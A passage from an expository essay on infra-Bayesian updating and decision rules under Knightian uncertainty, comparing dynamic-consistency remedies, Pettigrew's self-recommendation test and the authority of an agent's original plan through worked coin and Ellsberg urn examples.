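Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so the observation gives no reason to discard any prior, and rules that select priors by likelihood don't help here. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) describes a range of such rules, from keeping every prior to keeping only those that gave the observation its highest probability. In the coin example, all of these rules keep the whole set, so the agent says "heads".

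The infra-Bayesian update keeps both environments but starts COPY at a higher value. This matters when the agent can randomize, in which case its best plan is to say "heads" after heads with probability 5/19. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule, the range of w is the same as before, and every probability of saying "heads" from 0 to 10/19 has the same worst-case value, 10/19. The agent is therefore as willing to say "tails" for certain as to follow its plan, although doing so would lower the guarantee from 0.632 to 0.5. Unless it breaks ties in favor of its plan, it still has a reason to commit in advance. The infra-Bayesian agent strictly prefers to say "heads" with probability 5/19.

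Choosing the priors differently would not remove this weakness in general. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule that leaves the agent with an ordinary credal set can always keep a strict preference for the plan strict, and that no such rule can always preserve the ranking of the other continuations. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the whole ranking because it leaves the agent with a-measures instead of a credal set.

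The two approaches also need different information. Hanany and Klibanoff show that their agent must consider its menu of options. In the urn problem, the most cautious rule keeps probabilities of black from 1/2 to 4/7 in the first tree and from 4/9 to 1/2 in the second, so an agent could use the single probability 1/2 in both. If the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red, its best plans stay the same. But to keep to them, it now needs a probability of black of at least 19/36 in the first tree and at most 17/36 in the second, so no single probability works in both.

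To update on heads, the infra-Bayesian agent needs its off-history values, but it doesn't need to know which options it will have after heads. If a new option appears then, the agent can rank it correctly with the beliefs it already has. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent might have kept the wrong priors for ranking it.

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends their approach beyond maximin expected utility to other models of aversion to unknown odds and to models based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplies algorithms for computing the updates. If the credal set is rectangular, the most cautious rule keeps every prior, so the agent behaves as Epstein and Schneider's does.

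### Planning around later choices

Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism and places no restriction on the credal set, so the agent stays dynamically inconsistent. The agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when it makes earlier ones. Economists call this consistent planning or sophisticated choice, and the idea goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time. A naive agent, which assumes it will follow its plan, can end up with a result worse in every state than one it could have had, and Siniscalchi doesn't regard naive choice as rational.

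In the coin example, the sophisticated agent knows it will say "heads" after heads and "tails" after tails. It does not treat "always tails" as an option, because nothing in the problem lets it commit to that plan. It therefore expects a guarantee of only 0.3, and it will give up some utility to be bound to that plan or to avoid seeing the coin.

Siniscalchi argues that an agent that seems averse to information in this way still values it, but fears losing the power to commit. The coin example supports this if the agent can randomize, since looking is worth 0.132 to it when it can commit to its best plan and only 0.013 when it can't. An agent limited to definite answers gains nothing from the information, because its best plan is to say "tails" either way, so only the loss of commitment matters to it.

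Consistent planning lets the agent anticipate its own choices, but it does not make the agent reflectively stable, because the agent would give something up to be able to commit. Rewriting its own decision procedure is one way to commit.

### Carrying out the plan

The economist Mark Machina (1989) and the philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended agents that carry out the plan they have adopted, which McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent says "tails" after heads because that was its plan, even though it would prefer "heads" if the problem had started at that point. It needs no outside device to bind it, and it keeps the guarantee of 0.5, or 0.632 if it can randomize.

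Machina's version restores consistency through the agent's later preferences, which rank continuations as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does when the fixed act is the agent's own plan. What the agent stood to gain or lose in the other branches therefore still affects the ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff note that when preferences are not separable across events, consistent updating has to respect the connections between those events.

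The infra-Bayesian update produces the same ranking but stores it in the agent's beliefs.

McClennen's formal condition is stronger. As Hanany and Klibanoff read it, the best plan must lead to choices that are best after the event, and choices that are best after the event must also belong to a best plan. They object to the second requirement with the example of someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one event has happened, betting the whole budget on it would have been best, but that doesn't mean it was a good plan.

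Resolute choice and updateless choice lead to the same action when the agent has planned ahead, but they can differ when it hasn't. An agent that first hears of the coin example after the coin has landed heads has no plan to carry out, so resoluteness gives it no reason to say "tails". An updateless agent would still work out which policy has the highest guarantee from the starting point and follow that policy.

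### Caring about the order of events

All the remedies so far assume reduction, meaning that an agent judges a plan only by its outcome in each possible state of the world. Two plans with the same outcome in every state are then equally good, regardless of the order in which the agent learns things. Li's 2020 work on preferences for partial information and Gul and Pesendorfer's theory both relax this assumption.

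One example uses a fair coin and a ball drawn from an urn with blue and green balls in unknown proportions. The agent wins $1 if the ball is blue and the coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If it sees the ball first, it has an even chance of winning, whatever the colour. If it sees the coin first, it faces a bet on the ball's colour at unknown odds. The payoffs are the same in either order, but an agent that dislikes unknown odds may prefer to see the ball first.

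Their agent represents its ignorance by assigning blocks of probability to groups of states, without dividing a block among the states in its group. In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, 40 balls are certainly black, 30 certainly red and 30 certainly yellow, and a block of 20 may be red or yellow. Before conditioning, the agent divides each block among the possible observations, in proportion to how many of the block's states fit each one. If it will learn whether the ball is yellow, it counts 10 of the 20 as red and 10 as yellow. After "not yellow", it has 40 black balls and 40 red ones, so it is indifferent between the two bets in both trees. This removes the reversal, but it also removes the preference for black in one tree and for red in the other.

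Their model can't represent the credal set of the coin example, in which the fair coin partly offsets the agent's ignorance of its environment. The closest description gives each side of the coin probability 1/2 and leaves open which environment lies behind it. Working backwards through the two possible orders gives the following values.

| Plan | Environment revealed before the coin | Coin revealed before the environment |
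|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Match the coin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent sees the coin first, so it plans to match the coin and does. Its preference for "always tails" applies only to the other order of events, and it doesn't want to commit itself. This way of updating also rules out dilation, because the agent can't value a bet more highly beforehand than it will after every possible observation. In a case like the clinical trial, where the assignment comes first, the agent would decline the bet even before hearing the assignment.

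The theory removes the conflict by having the agent expect less from the start. The guarantee over COPY and REVERSE HEADS is 0.3, the same as under the rectangular set. Hanany and Klibanoff also doubt that it makes sense for a theory of updating, in which time has no importance of its own, to treat uncertainty differently at different points in a tree.

### Does every remedy have an absurd consequence?

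In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that the remedies only replace one oddity with others. They conclude that people who choose as Ellsberg described are making a mistake. In their view, people have learned to avoid bets whose odds an opponent could manipulate, and misapply this habit to urns that nobody can manipulate.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue against dynamically consistent agents with an example about sunk costs. An agent may pay a fee that raises its prize if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between betting on black and betting on red. By then the fee can't be recovered and can't affect what either bet pays. But paying it moved the agent from Hanany and Klibanoff's first tree to their second, so a dynamically consistent agent bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't. Economists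 teach their students to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider any other behavior irrational.

They also object that agents like Hanany and Klibanoff's distort their beliefs to fit their plans, whereas beliefs should change only in response to facts. They accuse sophisticated agents of avoiding free information.

Both sides use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational for an agent if the agent doesn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an agent shown these consequences ought to be embarrassed. Siniscalchi replies that some agents won't be, and that the critics are expressing their own preferences among models. For an agent that has given up consequentialism, letting past choices affect present preferences is "precisely what she is supposed to do". Pointing out dynamic inconsistency isn't enough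 to refute an agent that has considered and accepted it. Siniscalchi still shares some of the misgivings about giving up consequentialism.

Nehring, who also commented on the article, proposes that rational choice should aim to be robust rather than to avoid unknown odds, and that robust choice may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Siniscalchi's reply is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but reflective stability depends on whether an agent would gain by changing itself, regardless of what it finds embarrassing. On this test, the sunk-cost case doesn't count against the consistent agent. If that agent ignored what a yellow ball would have paid, its guarantee in the second tree would fall, so it has no reason to change. The sophisticated agent may feel no embarrassment and still pay to rewrite itself. The criticism also doesn't affect Kosoy's motive for worst-case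 choice, which comes from the limits of any hypothesis class, not from how people bet on urns.

The table compares the remedies for an agent limited to definite answers. Its last column gives the guarantee over the two original environments.

| Remedy | What it gives up | Answer after heads | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular sets (Epstein and Schneider) | Free choice of credal set | "Heads" | 0.3 |
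| Selecting priors (Hanany and Klibanoff) | Consequentialism, and updating that doesn't depend on the menu | "Tails" | 0.5 |
| Consistent planning (Siniscalchi) | Dynamic consistency | "Heads" | 0.3 |
| Resolute choice (Machina, McClennen) | Consequentialism | "Tails" | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity to order (Li, Gul and Pesendorfer) | Reduction | "Heads" | 0.3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update (Kosoy and Appel) | Consequentialism, and beliefs that form a credal set | "Tails" | 0.5 |

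## Whether a consistent worst-case agent still has a reason to become precise

An agent that keeps to its plan doesn't need a commitment device, but it might still gain by replacing its credal set with a single distribution. One argument for replacing it is that a worst-case agent with a good plan already acts like a precise agent, so its credal set makes no difference. The other is that an agent using maximin expected utility would not choose that rule if it had to pick one before knowing what problem it would face.

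### The prior that matches a policy

In the coin example, an agent limited to definite answers does best by always saying "tails". A precise agent gives COPY a probability c. After heads, it expects 1 − c from saying "tails" and c + 0.1(1 − c) from saying "heads", so it says "tails" if c is below 9/19 (about 0.474). After tails, it says "tails" for any c above 0. Every prior between 0 and 9/19 therefore leads to the same policy as the worst-case rule, so an observer could not tell the agents apart.

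This is an instance of a general result by Abraham Wald. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes from it that an agent using Wald's approach, including his worst-case rule, always chooses as if it maximized expected utility, even though its preferences may not fit expected utility theory.

For an agent that can randomize, the match follows from the minimax theorem, which says that under mild conditions

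max_π min_p E_p[u(π)] = min_p max_π E_p[u(π)].

Let V be this common value, π* the policy that guarantees it, and p* the least favourable prior, under which the best policy is worth only V. Under p*, π* is worth at least V, because it guarantees V, and at most V, because no policy is worth more. A precise agent with prior p* would therefore rate π* as highly as any other policy.

In the coin example, p* gives COPY a probability of 9/19. If the agent says "heads" after heads with probability q, a precise agent with this prior values the policy at

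(9/19)(0.5 + 0.5q) + (10/19)(0.75 − 0.45q) = 12/19.

Because q cancels out, the precise agent expects 0.632 whatever q it chooses. This equals the worst-case agent's best guarantee, but only q = 5/19 guarantees it. The precise agent's beliefs are compatible with choosing 5/19 but give it no reason to do so. If it breaks the tie by always saying "heads" after heads, its guarantee falls to 0.3, and if it always says "tails", its guarantee is 0.5. With a slightly different prior, it strictly prefers one of these two policies.

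If the agent cannot randomize, there may be no prior that would lead a precise agent to make the same choices. Suppose a safe answer earns 0.4 in either of two environments, one risky answer earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and another risky answer earns the reverse. The worst-case agent gives the safe answer. No precise agent would, because any prior over the two environments gives at least one risky answer an expected payoff of 0.5 or more.

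*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes a richer problem of this kind. The agent sees two draws from an urn of green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. It then bets on green, bets on yellow, or takes a bet with a known 49% chance of winning. A precise agent never takes the 49% bet, because it always gives at least one colour a probability of 1/2 or more. Yet some rules that take this bet after exactly one of the four possible pairs of draws are undominated, meaning no other definite rule does at least as well for every urn and better for some.

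Maximin expected utility with the full set of priors selects a different rule, which bets on green after two green balls and on yellow after two yellow ones. After a mixed sample, it bets on green if the colours came in one order and on yellow if they came in the other. This rule wins at least half the time whatever the urn contains. The worst-case agent acts like a precise one here because it can hedge across its observations.

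### One prior for several problems

The matching prior depends on the payoffs as well as on what the agent knows about its environment. The table shows the coin example with one payoff changed at a time.

| Version | Best definite plan | Priors on COPY that strictly favor it | Matching prior on COPY if the agent can randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Always say "tails" (guarantees 0.5) | Between 0 and 9/19 | 9/19 |
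| REVERSE HEADS pays 1 after tails, not 0.5 | Match the coin (guarantees 0.55) | Above 9/19 | 9/19 |
| COPY pays 0.5 for correctly saying "heads", not 1 | Always say "tails" (guarantees 0.5) | Between 0 and 9/14 | 9/14 |

No single prior makes the right definite plan strictly best in both of the first two versions, though a prior of exactly 9/19 makes the two leading plans tie in each. When randomizing is allowed, a precise agent with the original matching prior will always say "tails" in the third version, which guarantees 0.5, while the best randomized policy guarantees 0.589.

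An agent therefore cannot replace its credal set with "the prior it already acts on" without specifying a problem. But if it knows how likely each problem is, it might find one prior that works well across all of them.

### Pettigrew's test

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) evaluates a decision rule by applying it to the choice of a decision rule. It calls a rule self-recommending if the rule permits choosing itself, and self-undermining if it does not. Being self-recommending does not show that a rule is correct, since a rule that permits everything is also self-recommending.

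Pettigrew proposed the test partly because arguments from bad sequences of bets, like the ones against Percy, show only that a rule does badly in certain situations, and it might make up for this in others. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew, 2025) gives the example of a very risk-averse agent that is equally likely to be offered two opposite bets on a tennis match or the same bet twice. Accepting both opposite bets would guarantee a profit, but the agent still prefers to decline every bet, because accepting them all would expose it to a larger loss if it were offered the same bet twice.

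Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, make the test exact. A decision problem D is a finite set of available acts. A picking strategy s selects one act, s(D), from each problem the agent might face, and it earns whatever the selected act earns. If the agent gives each problem a probability μ(D) that doesn't depend on the state of the world, a distribution p over states values the strategy at

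Σ_D μ(D) · E_p[u(s(D))].

A precise agent can maximize each term separately, as with the branches of an ordinary decision tree, so expected utility theory passes. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove the converse, that a precise agent approves only strategies that it is certain will maximize its expected utility in whatever problem comes up.

Maximin expected utility, also called Γ-maximin, fails in a version of Ellsberg's problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent will face one of two problems with equal probability. The table gives the payoffs in pounds.

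| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 1: bet on black, plus £1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Problem 2: bet on red or yellow, plus £1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Problem 2: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average if the agent refuses the extra £1 in both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average if the agent takes the extra £1 in both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In problem 1, the bet on red has a worst-case expected value of £3.33, and the bet on black has one of £1. In problem 2, the bet on black or yellow is worth £6.67, and the bet on red or yellow at least £4.33. An agent that judges each problem separately therefore gives up the extra pound both times. But before the agent learns which problem it will face, the same rule favours taking the pound in both, because that strategy is worth £6 whatever ball comes up, while the agent's separate choices are worth £5.

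The failure extends beyond this pair of problems. Pettigrew considers problems with two options and two states, where each payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the agent's probabilities for one state range from 0 to some higher value, maximin expected utility guarantees less than maximizing expected utility with the midpoint of the range. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) gives a similar result for three options and a range from 0.3 to 0.4, where the agent would prefer a precise probability of 0.35.

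The most general result, by Pettigrew and colleagues, assumes that the agent has precise probabilities for the problems it might face. It also assumes that, for every distribution over states, the probability of a problem in which two acts tie for the highest expected utility is zero. A worst-case agent then approves only strategies that are certain to maximize expected utility for some single distribution in its credal set. If a strategy is not certain to maximize expected utility for any single distribution, another strategy has a higher average payoff in every state, as happened with the extra pound.

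### Choosing one policy for all the problems

When the agent learns which problem it faces, it makes an observation. In the test, this observation gives no information about the urn, so prior-by-prior updating leaves the credal set unchanged, and the agent then judges the problem in isolation. The failure is therefore another case of the dynamic inconsistency that the infra-Bayesian update and updateless choice remove.

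An updateless agent treats the two problems as branches of one tree. The policy with the highest guarantee takes the extra pound in both, and the agent follows it whichever problem it gets. An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice after learning which problem it faces. Let x be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. In problem 1, the agent also counts the value of its plan for problem 2, ½(11 − 10x). Betting on black is then worth £6 in total for every x, while betting on red has a worst-case total of £3.83. Because no rewrite beats the best policy, neither agent would gain from a different rule.

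But a precise agent that gives black a probability of 1/3 would make the same two choices. The general result implies that, under its assumptions, a consistent agent that passes the test always follows a strategy that some precise agent would also follow. The remaining question is how the consistent agent arrives at the prior it seems to use.

This depends on the problems it expects. Suppose that a coin's probability of heads, h, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, as in Percy's bets. The agent will be offered a single bet that pays 1 if it wins, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent pays up to a for a bet on heads and up to b for a bet on tails, its expected gains are

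- ha − a²/2 from an offer to bet on heads, and
- (1 − h)b − b²/2 from an offer to bet on tails.

If the agent judges each bet separately, either one is acceptable up to a price of 0.40. The table gives the guarantees of this rule, two precise agents and the best policy for different probabilities that the offer is a bet on heads.

| Strategy | 50% chance of a heads bet | 80% chance | Unknown chance between 20% and 80% |
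|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each bet by itself (pay up to 0.40 for either) | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Precise, heads at 0.5 (pay up to 0.50 for either) | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Precise, heads at 0.4 (pay up to 0.40 for heads, 0.60 for tails) | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Best whole policy | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

When both bets are equally likely, the best policy is the one a precise agent would follow if it gave heads a probability of 0.5. When a bet on heads is much more likely, the worst case for the policy is that heads is improbable, so the agent acts as if the probability of heads were 0.4. In that case, an agent that had already fixed its prior at 0.5, the midpoint of the range, would do slightly worse than if it had kept its earlier, inconsistent rule. So the midpoint's success in Pettigrew's examples depends on the distribution of problems.

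The last column does not assume that the agent has a precise probability for each problem. The best policy is now to pay up to 0.44 for either a bet on heads or a bet on tails. At a price of 0.47, the agent refuses both, which no precise agent would do if it thought the offer had nothing to do with the coin. The agent is still averse to unknown odds and still dynamically consistent.

A precise agent could imitate this policy if it believed that the bookmaker tends to offer losing bets. It would have to treat the offer of a bet on heads as evidence that heads has a probability of only 0.44, and likewise for tails. Such an agent would be a milder version of Soares's paranoid Perry. The worst-case agent needs no such belief about the bookmaker.

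### Rules for complete ignorance

Some older decision rules use no probabilities. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, maximax by their best, and the Hurwicz criterion by a weighted average of the two. Pettigrew shows that all three are self-recommending, unlike maximin expected utility.

Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a maximin agent might face any problem with two options and two states. In some of these problems, both options give a utility of 0 in one of the states, so every decision rule has a worst outcome of 0. Maximin therefore rates all rules equally, including itself.

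Pettigrew acknowledges that passing is not very impressive if a rule passes because it rules out hardly anything. Pettigrew therefore strengthens maximin to also reject any weakly dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The strengthened rule still passes. If another rule weakly dominated it, then in some problem the other rule's choice would weakly dominate its own, but the strengthened rule never chooses a weakly dominated option.

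Maximin expected utility fails where maximin passes because probabilities for the problems allow good results in one to offset bad results in another. This offsetting disappears when the agent is completely ignorant of which problem it will face. In the Ellsberg example, the worst-case agent would then approve of its original strategy of refusing the extra pound, which guarantees £3.33. But this guarantee depends only on problem 1, so the agent no longer cares what it does in problem 2, and it passes partly for the same unimpressive reason that maximin does. In the last column of the coin table, by contrast, the agent is only partly ignorant and has a definite best policy, which no precise agent with the same view of the bookmaker would follow.

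### Replies to the test

Pettigrew and colleagues give two reasons why a self-undermining rule can't be correct. If it were, it would be right to forbid its own use, but using the correct theory of rational choice can't be irrational. The rule also creates a dilemma, because someone facing a problem must choose between the option the rule now recommends and the one that follows from the strategy it endorsed.

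One reply is that theories of choice apply only to ordinary decisions, not to choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that proponents of these theories present them as universal, and that every choice between strategies has an ordinary counterpart. In the Ellsberg example, someone could toss a fair coin, draw a ball and pay according to both results, which would give the same chances of the same payoffs as the choice between strategies. A rule that treated the two cases differently would have to depend on something other than probabilities and utilities.

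A second reply is to change how the agent updates. The agent's later choices can agree with its preferred strategy if it changes its beliefs when it learns which problem it faces, even though the problem is independent of the state. Pettigrew and colleagues discuss this for theories of risk aversion and call it "a significant bullet to bite". The infra-Bayesian update is similar, but it changes the off-history values that go with each distribution rather than treating the problem as evidence about the urn. It again gives up consequentialism.

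One might also doubt that an agent will ever be uncertain in the required way. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this to the standard answer to betting arguments, that one is unlikely to meet a bookmaker who offers just the wrong bets. Their general result weakens this reply, because it covers a wide range of precise probabilities for the problems. They add that it would be troubling if an agent had to abandon its decision rule once it had enough evidence to make those probabilities precise. That criticism is fair for an agent that judges each problem by itself, but an agent that applies maximin to whole policies would not have to abandon its rule, because the rule already recommends acting like a precise agent in those cases.

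A resolute agent could likewise use its theory once, to choose a strategy, and then stick to it. Pettigrew argues that for agents with imprecise beliefs this amounts to permissivism about precise beliefs, the view that an agent should have a single probability distribution but that its evidence allows many. This fits a theory that leaves the choice of distribution open, such as E-admissibility, which permits any act that maximizes expected utility for at least one distribution in the credal set. E-admissibility passes a weaker form of the test, in which only some of the strategies that fit a rule have to be acceptable. The agent must coordinate its choices across problems so that they all fit one distribution, rather than pick at random among the permitted acts.

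Maximin over policies is less permissive. The credal set and the mix of problems determine the distribution the agent acts on, as in the shift from 0.5 to 0.4 when bets on heads became more likely. If the agent's uncertainty about the problems is also Knightian, there may be no single distribution over states for it to act on.

Another worry is that expected utility theory passes the test only when the state does not depend on the agent's choice. Pettigrew raises the possibility that every theory of rational choice undermines itself in problems where it does. Pettigrew and colleagues excuse a causal decision theorist who would pay to become someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the change causes a better problem to arise. But in counterfactual mugging, a precise agent that updates by Bayes' rule also wants to commit itself in advance. A worst-case agent that rewrote itself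 as such an agent would lose its reflective stability in the problems that motivated updateless choice.

### Wanting to change, becoming precise and acting precisely

In both the Ellsberg and coin examples, the agent gains as much by keeping its credal set and following the best policy as by adopting a suitable prior. The test therefore shows that the agent should change how it chooses, but not that it should change its beliefs by becoming precise.

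When payoffs depend only on behavior, a precise successor can at best tie with a consistent agent. The agent might still accept such a successor if it took less computation to run. They tie only if the agent knows the right prior for all the problems it will meet and has the successor resolve any indifference in the right way. If the agent's uncertainty about those problems is Knightian, as in the last column of the coin table, the best precise successor that treats the offer as independent of the coin guarantees 0.095, while the agent as it is guarantees 0.097.

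Acting like a precise agent also doesn't make an agent precise, as Pettigrew and colleagues argue in defending E-admissibility. An agent that coordinates its choices acts as if it had one true distribution, but its credal set need not represent a precise probability it has failed to identify. It may also find two acts incomparable where a precise agent would rank them or be indifferent. For a worst-case agent, the difference appears when the problem changes. The agent in the coin table acts on a probability of 0.5 for one mix of bets and 0.4 for another without having learned anything about the coin, which a precise agent with a fixed prior could not do.

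## The authority of the original plan

A consistent worst-case agent has nothing to gain by rewriting itself, because its later choices follow a plan that looked best at the start. But once the agent has seen a coin land heads, why should it still follow a plan that was good partly because of what would have happened after tails?

### Why side with the earlier self?

The reader who suggested paying 0.1 for "heads" in the coin example asked Kosoy and Appel why the disagreement between the two selves counted against the later self and not the earlier one.

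Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so a precise agent also needs a reason to make its present beliefs agree with its past ones, and some people deny that it has such a reason. Kosoy gave two reasons to care about consistency anyway. An earlier self may be able to enforce its view, for example by designing the agents that come after it. And learning theory defines regret relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to keep regret low should stay consistent with that prior.

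The comparison with Bayes' rule is only partly right. In an ordinary decision tree, an agent with precise probabilities that only looks ahead still prefers its original plan. A worst-case agent may come to prefer a different action, and then it has to choose between that action and the plan.

The point about guarantees is more convincing, at least for someone who cares how the agent does overall. Suppose a designer runs 1,000 copies of the agent in the same unknown environment, each with its own coin. If they always say "tails", they earn about 500 in total in the worse environment. If they match the coin, they earn about 300, so the designer wants them to say "tails". But in COPY, the roughly 500 copies that see heads earn nothing, although each could have earned 1 by saying "heads". A copy that cares about the total will accept this, but a copy that cares only about its own reward may not.

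Appel replied by asking whether the reader would pay in a single round of counterfactual mugging, whether they would pay if the game were repeated, and whether they would pay beforehand for a device that forced them to pay later. Someone who would buy the device agrees that paying is a good plan, but it doesn't follow that someone without the device should pay after seeing heads.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the reason to pay is something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as separate from decision theory. On this view, the reader could be right that "heads" is the better bet once the coin has landed heads, and Kosoy and Appel could still be right that the agent should say "tails". But an agent that doesn't value such cooperation would have no reason to start cooperating after seeing the coin.

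### A coin toss disclosed after the choice

Another commenter described a case in which the agent hears about the other branch only after it has chosen. The agent walks into a room and learns that it is in one of two worlds. World A pays 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", and world B does the reverse. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which world it is in, so either answer guarantees only 0, and it arbitrarily says "heads".

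A voice then explains that a fair coin landed heads. If it had landed tails, world A would have paid 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads", and world B would have paid 0.5 for either. The commenter asked whether the agent should reconsider, given that nothing about the choice in the room has changed.

Once the voice's story is added, this case is Kosoy and Appel's original coin example, with world A as COPY and world B as REVERSE HEADS. Suppose the agent would have said "tails" after tails. Its whole plan then guarantees 0.5 if it says "tails" in the room and only 0.25 if it says "heads". A consistent agent that can still change its answer should therefore switch to "tails". One reply compared the case to refusing Omega's request for $10 and only then hearing about the coin and the $100. Someone who would pay in the usual version could reasonably change their mind and pay here too.

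This reasoning assumes that the agent's starting point includes only the story it happened to hear. Suppose instead that the agent had known from the start that it would hear one of two voices, with equal probability. The second voice tells the same story with the worlds swapped, so the payoff after tails would have been 1 in world B and 0.5 in world A. The table gives the value of each plan, assuming the agent would have given the best answer after tails.

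| Answer after the first voice | Answer after the second voice | World A | World B | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The agent should now give the two voices different answers, but it doesn't matter which voice gets which, so the first voice's story no longer favors "tails". What the agent should do about a branch it learns about late therefore depends on which other stories it thought it might hear, and an agent that has just walked into a room may have no view about that.

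The agent also has to decide whether to believe the voice. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's work said they would first want proof that they were dealing with Omega, and could think of no way to tell an honest predictor from a dishonest one. Appel replied that people can judge a predictor by its record, as they judge other people, and mentioned having put someone in a similar situation and paid out. Another reply was to imagine the game repeating until the agent is convinced it works as described.

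Repetition helps, because the coin will sometimes land tails and the agent will see what happens. In a single game, the agent never observes the payoffs on which its answer depends. A dishonest voice could get it to say "tails" by telling only the first story, or "heads" by telling only the second. An agent that ignores branches that did not occur cannot be manipulated this way.

### Beliefs that depend on goals

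The infra-Bayesian update uses the agent's utility function and its plan for the other branches, so the agent can't simply pass the updated state on to another agent with different goals. If its own goals change, it has to go back to its starting set and update again.

In the AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy was unsure how to apply the theory to ordinary advice about rationality, such as calibrating one's beliefs. When a forecaster is calibrated, events it gives a 70% probability, for example, happen 70% of the time. The updated agent's probabilities can't be calibrated in both trees of the urn problem, because black balls are equally common in both but the agent gives black a different probability in each.

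One critic contrasted this with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time without depending on anyone's utility function. Kosoy answered that logical induction has no interesting guarantees for agents that learn by acting. That lack of guarantees is a good reason to want a different theory, but the critic was right about the difference.

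Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarized the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked what fact about the world determines the agent's set of a-measures. Shah imagined a sequence of bits in which a fair coin produces the even bits and another agent chooses the odd ones. In this example, Shah suspects that the other agent slightly favors 1, so a cautious person might make a small bet on 1. Kosoy noted that an agent with an ordinary credal set would not make a small bet. If it is offered a single bet and its utility is linear in money, it does best by betting either as much as it can or nothing. An agent whose distributions come with different values of b may do best by betting an amount in between.

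For example, suppose the agent has 0.5 and can stake any amount x of it on 1 at even odds. It considers probabilities of 1 from 0.45 to 0.65. Its expected wealth is 0.5 − 0.1x at the low end and 0.5 + 0.3x at the high end, so it stakes nothing. Now suppose b is 0.05 at the low end and falls linearly to 0 at the high end. Expected wealth plus b is then 0.55 − 0.1x at the low end and 0.5 + 0.3x at the high end. The guarantee is highest where these are equal, at x = 0.125, so the agent stakes a quarter of its money.

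The 0.05 might reflect something about whoever chooses the bits, or someone might have picked it because it produces the cautious bet. Shah worried that people use the theory to find a set that rationalizes the agent's behavior, when they should start from the facts and derive the behavior from them.

Kosoy replied that an ordinary credal set represents the claim that the true distribution is in the set. If that claim is true, the agent can expect at least its guarantee, but otherwise the theory gives no lower bound. When the values of b differ, the lower bound depends on the true distribution, and Kosoy suggested reading the set as a fuzzy property that a distribution can have to some degree. In the betting example, the guarantee is 0.5375. The agent can expect at least that if the probability of 1 is 0.65, but only at least 0.4875 if it is 0.45.

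This explains what guarantee such a set provides, but not why a distribution should belong to it only partly. After an update, the reason is what the agent had at stake in other branches, not how well the distribution fits the evidence.

At the start, there are no past branches to supply values of b. Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want from a policy can be written as an infra-Bayesian environment. This is useful for a designer, but it means a starting set may express what someone wants from the agent rather than what the agent believes about the world.

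In answering Shah's example, Appel keeps the starting beliefs factual. The agent can give some prior weight to a hypothesis on which the odd bits are partly predictable, and some to a hypothesis that leaves them open. The best policy would probably be to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop after losing too often. Each hypothesis can then be an ordinary credal set, and different values of b appear only when the agent updates.

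### Which moment counts as the start?

Filan asked Kosoy whether someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism in middle age should judge their policy from the day they were born, the day they first heard of the theory or the day they converted. Kosoy had not considered this before, but thought the convert should act as if they had been infra-Bayesian since birth and had behaved differently until converting. The update rule does this automatically, because it uses the agent's actual policy in the other branches. Kosoy expected the convert to have the usual guarantees from then on, except that they could not undo anything irreversible.

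The agent's choice can depend on the date it takes as its starting point. Suppose an agent converts just after seeing heads, and would have said "tails" if it had seen tails. It says "tails" if its starting point is before the toss, but "heads" if its starting point is the moment of conversion, because it then considers only what can still happen.

The argument from self-modification does not support following the plan that looked best at the agent's birth. An agent that has seen heads and updated prior by prior prefers to say "heads". If it could then rewrite itself, it would choose a successor that keeps to plans made from that point on, and would reject one that carries out the plan from before the toss. Reflective stability therefore preserves whichever plan looks best when the agent first becomes consistent. Only someone who acts before the toss, such as the agent's designer, has a reason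 to choose an earlier starting point.

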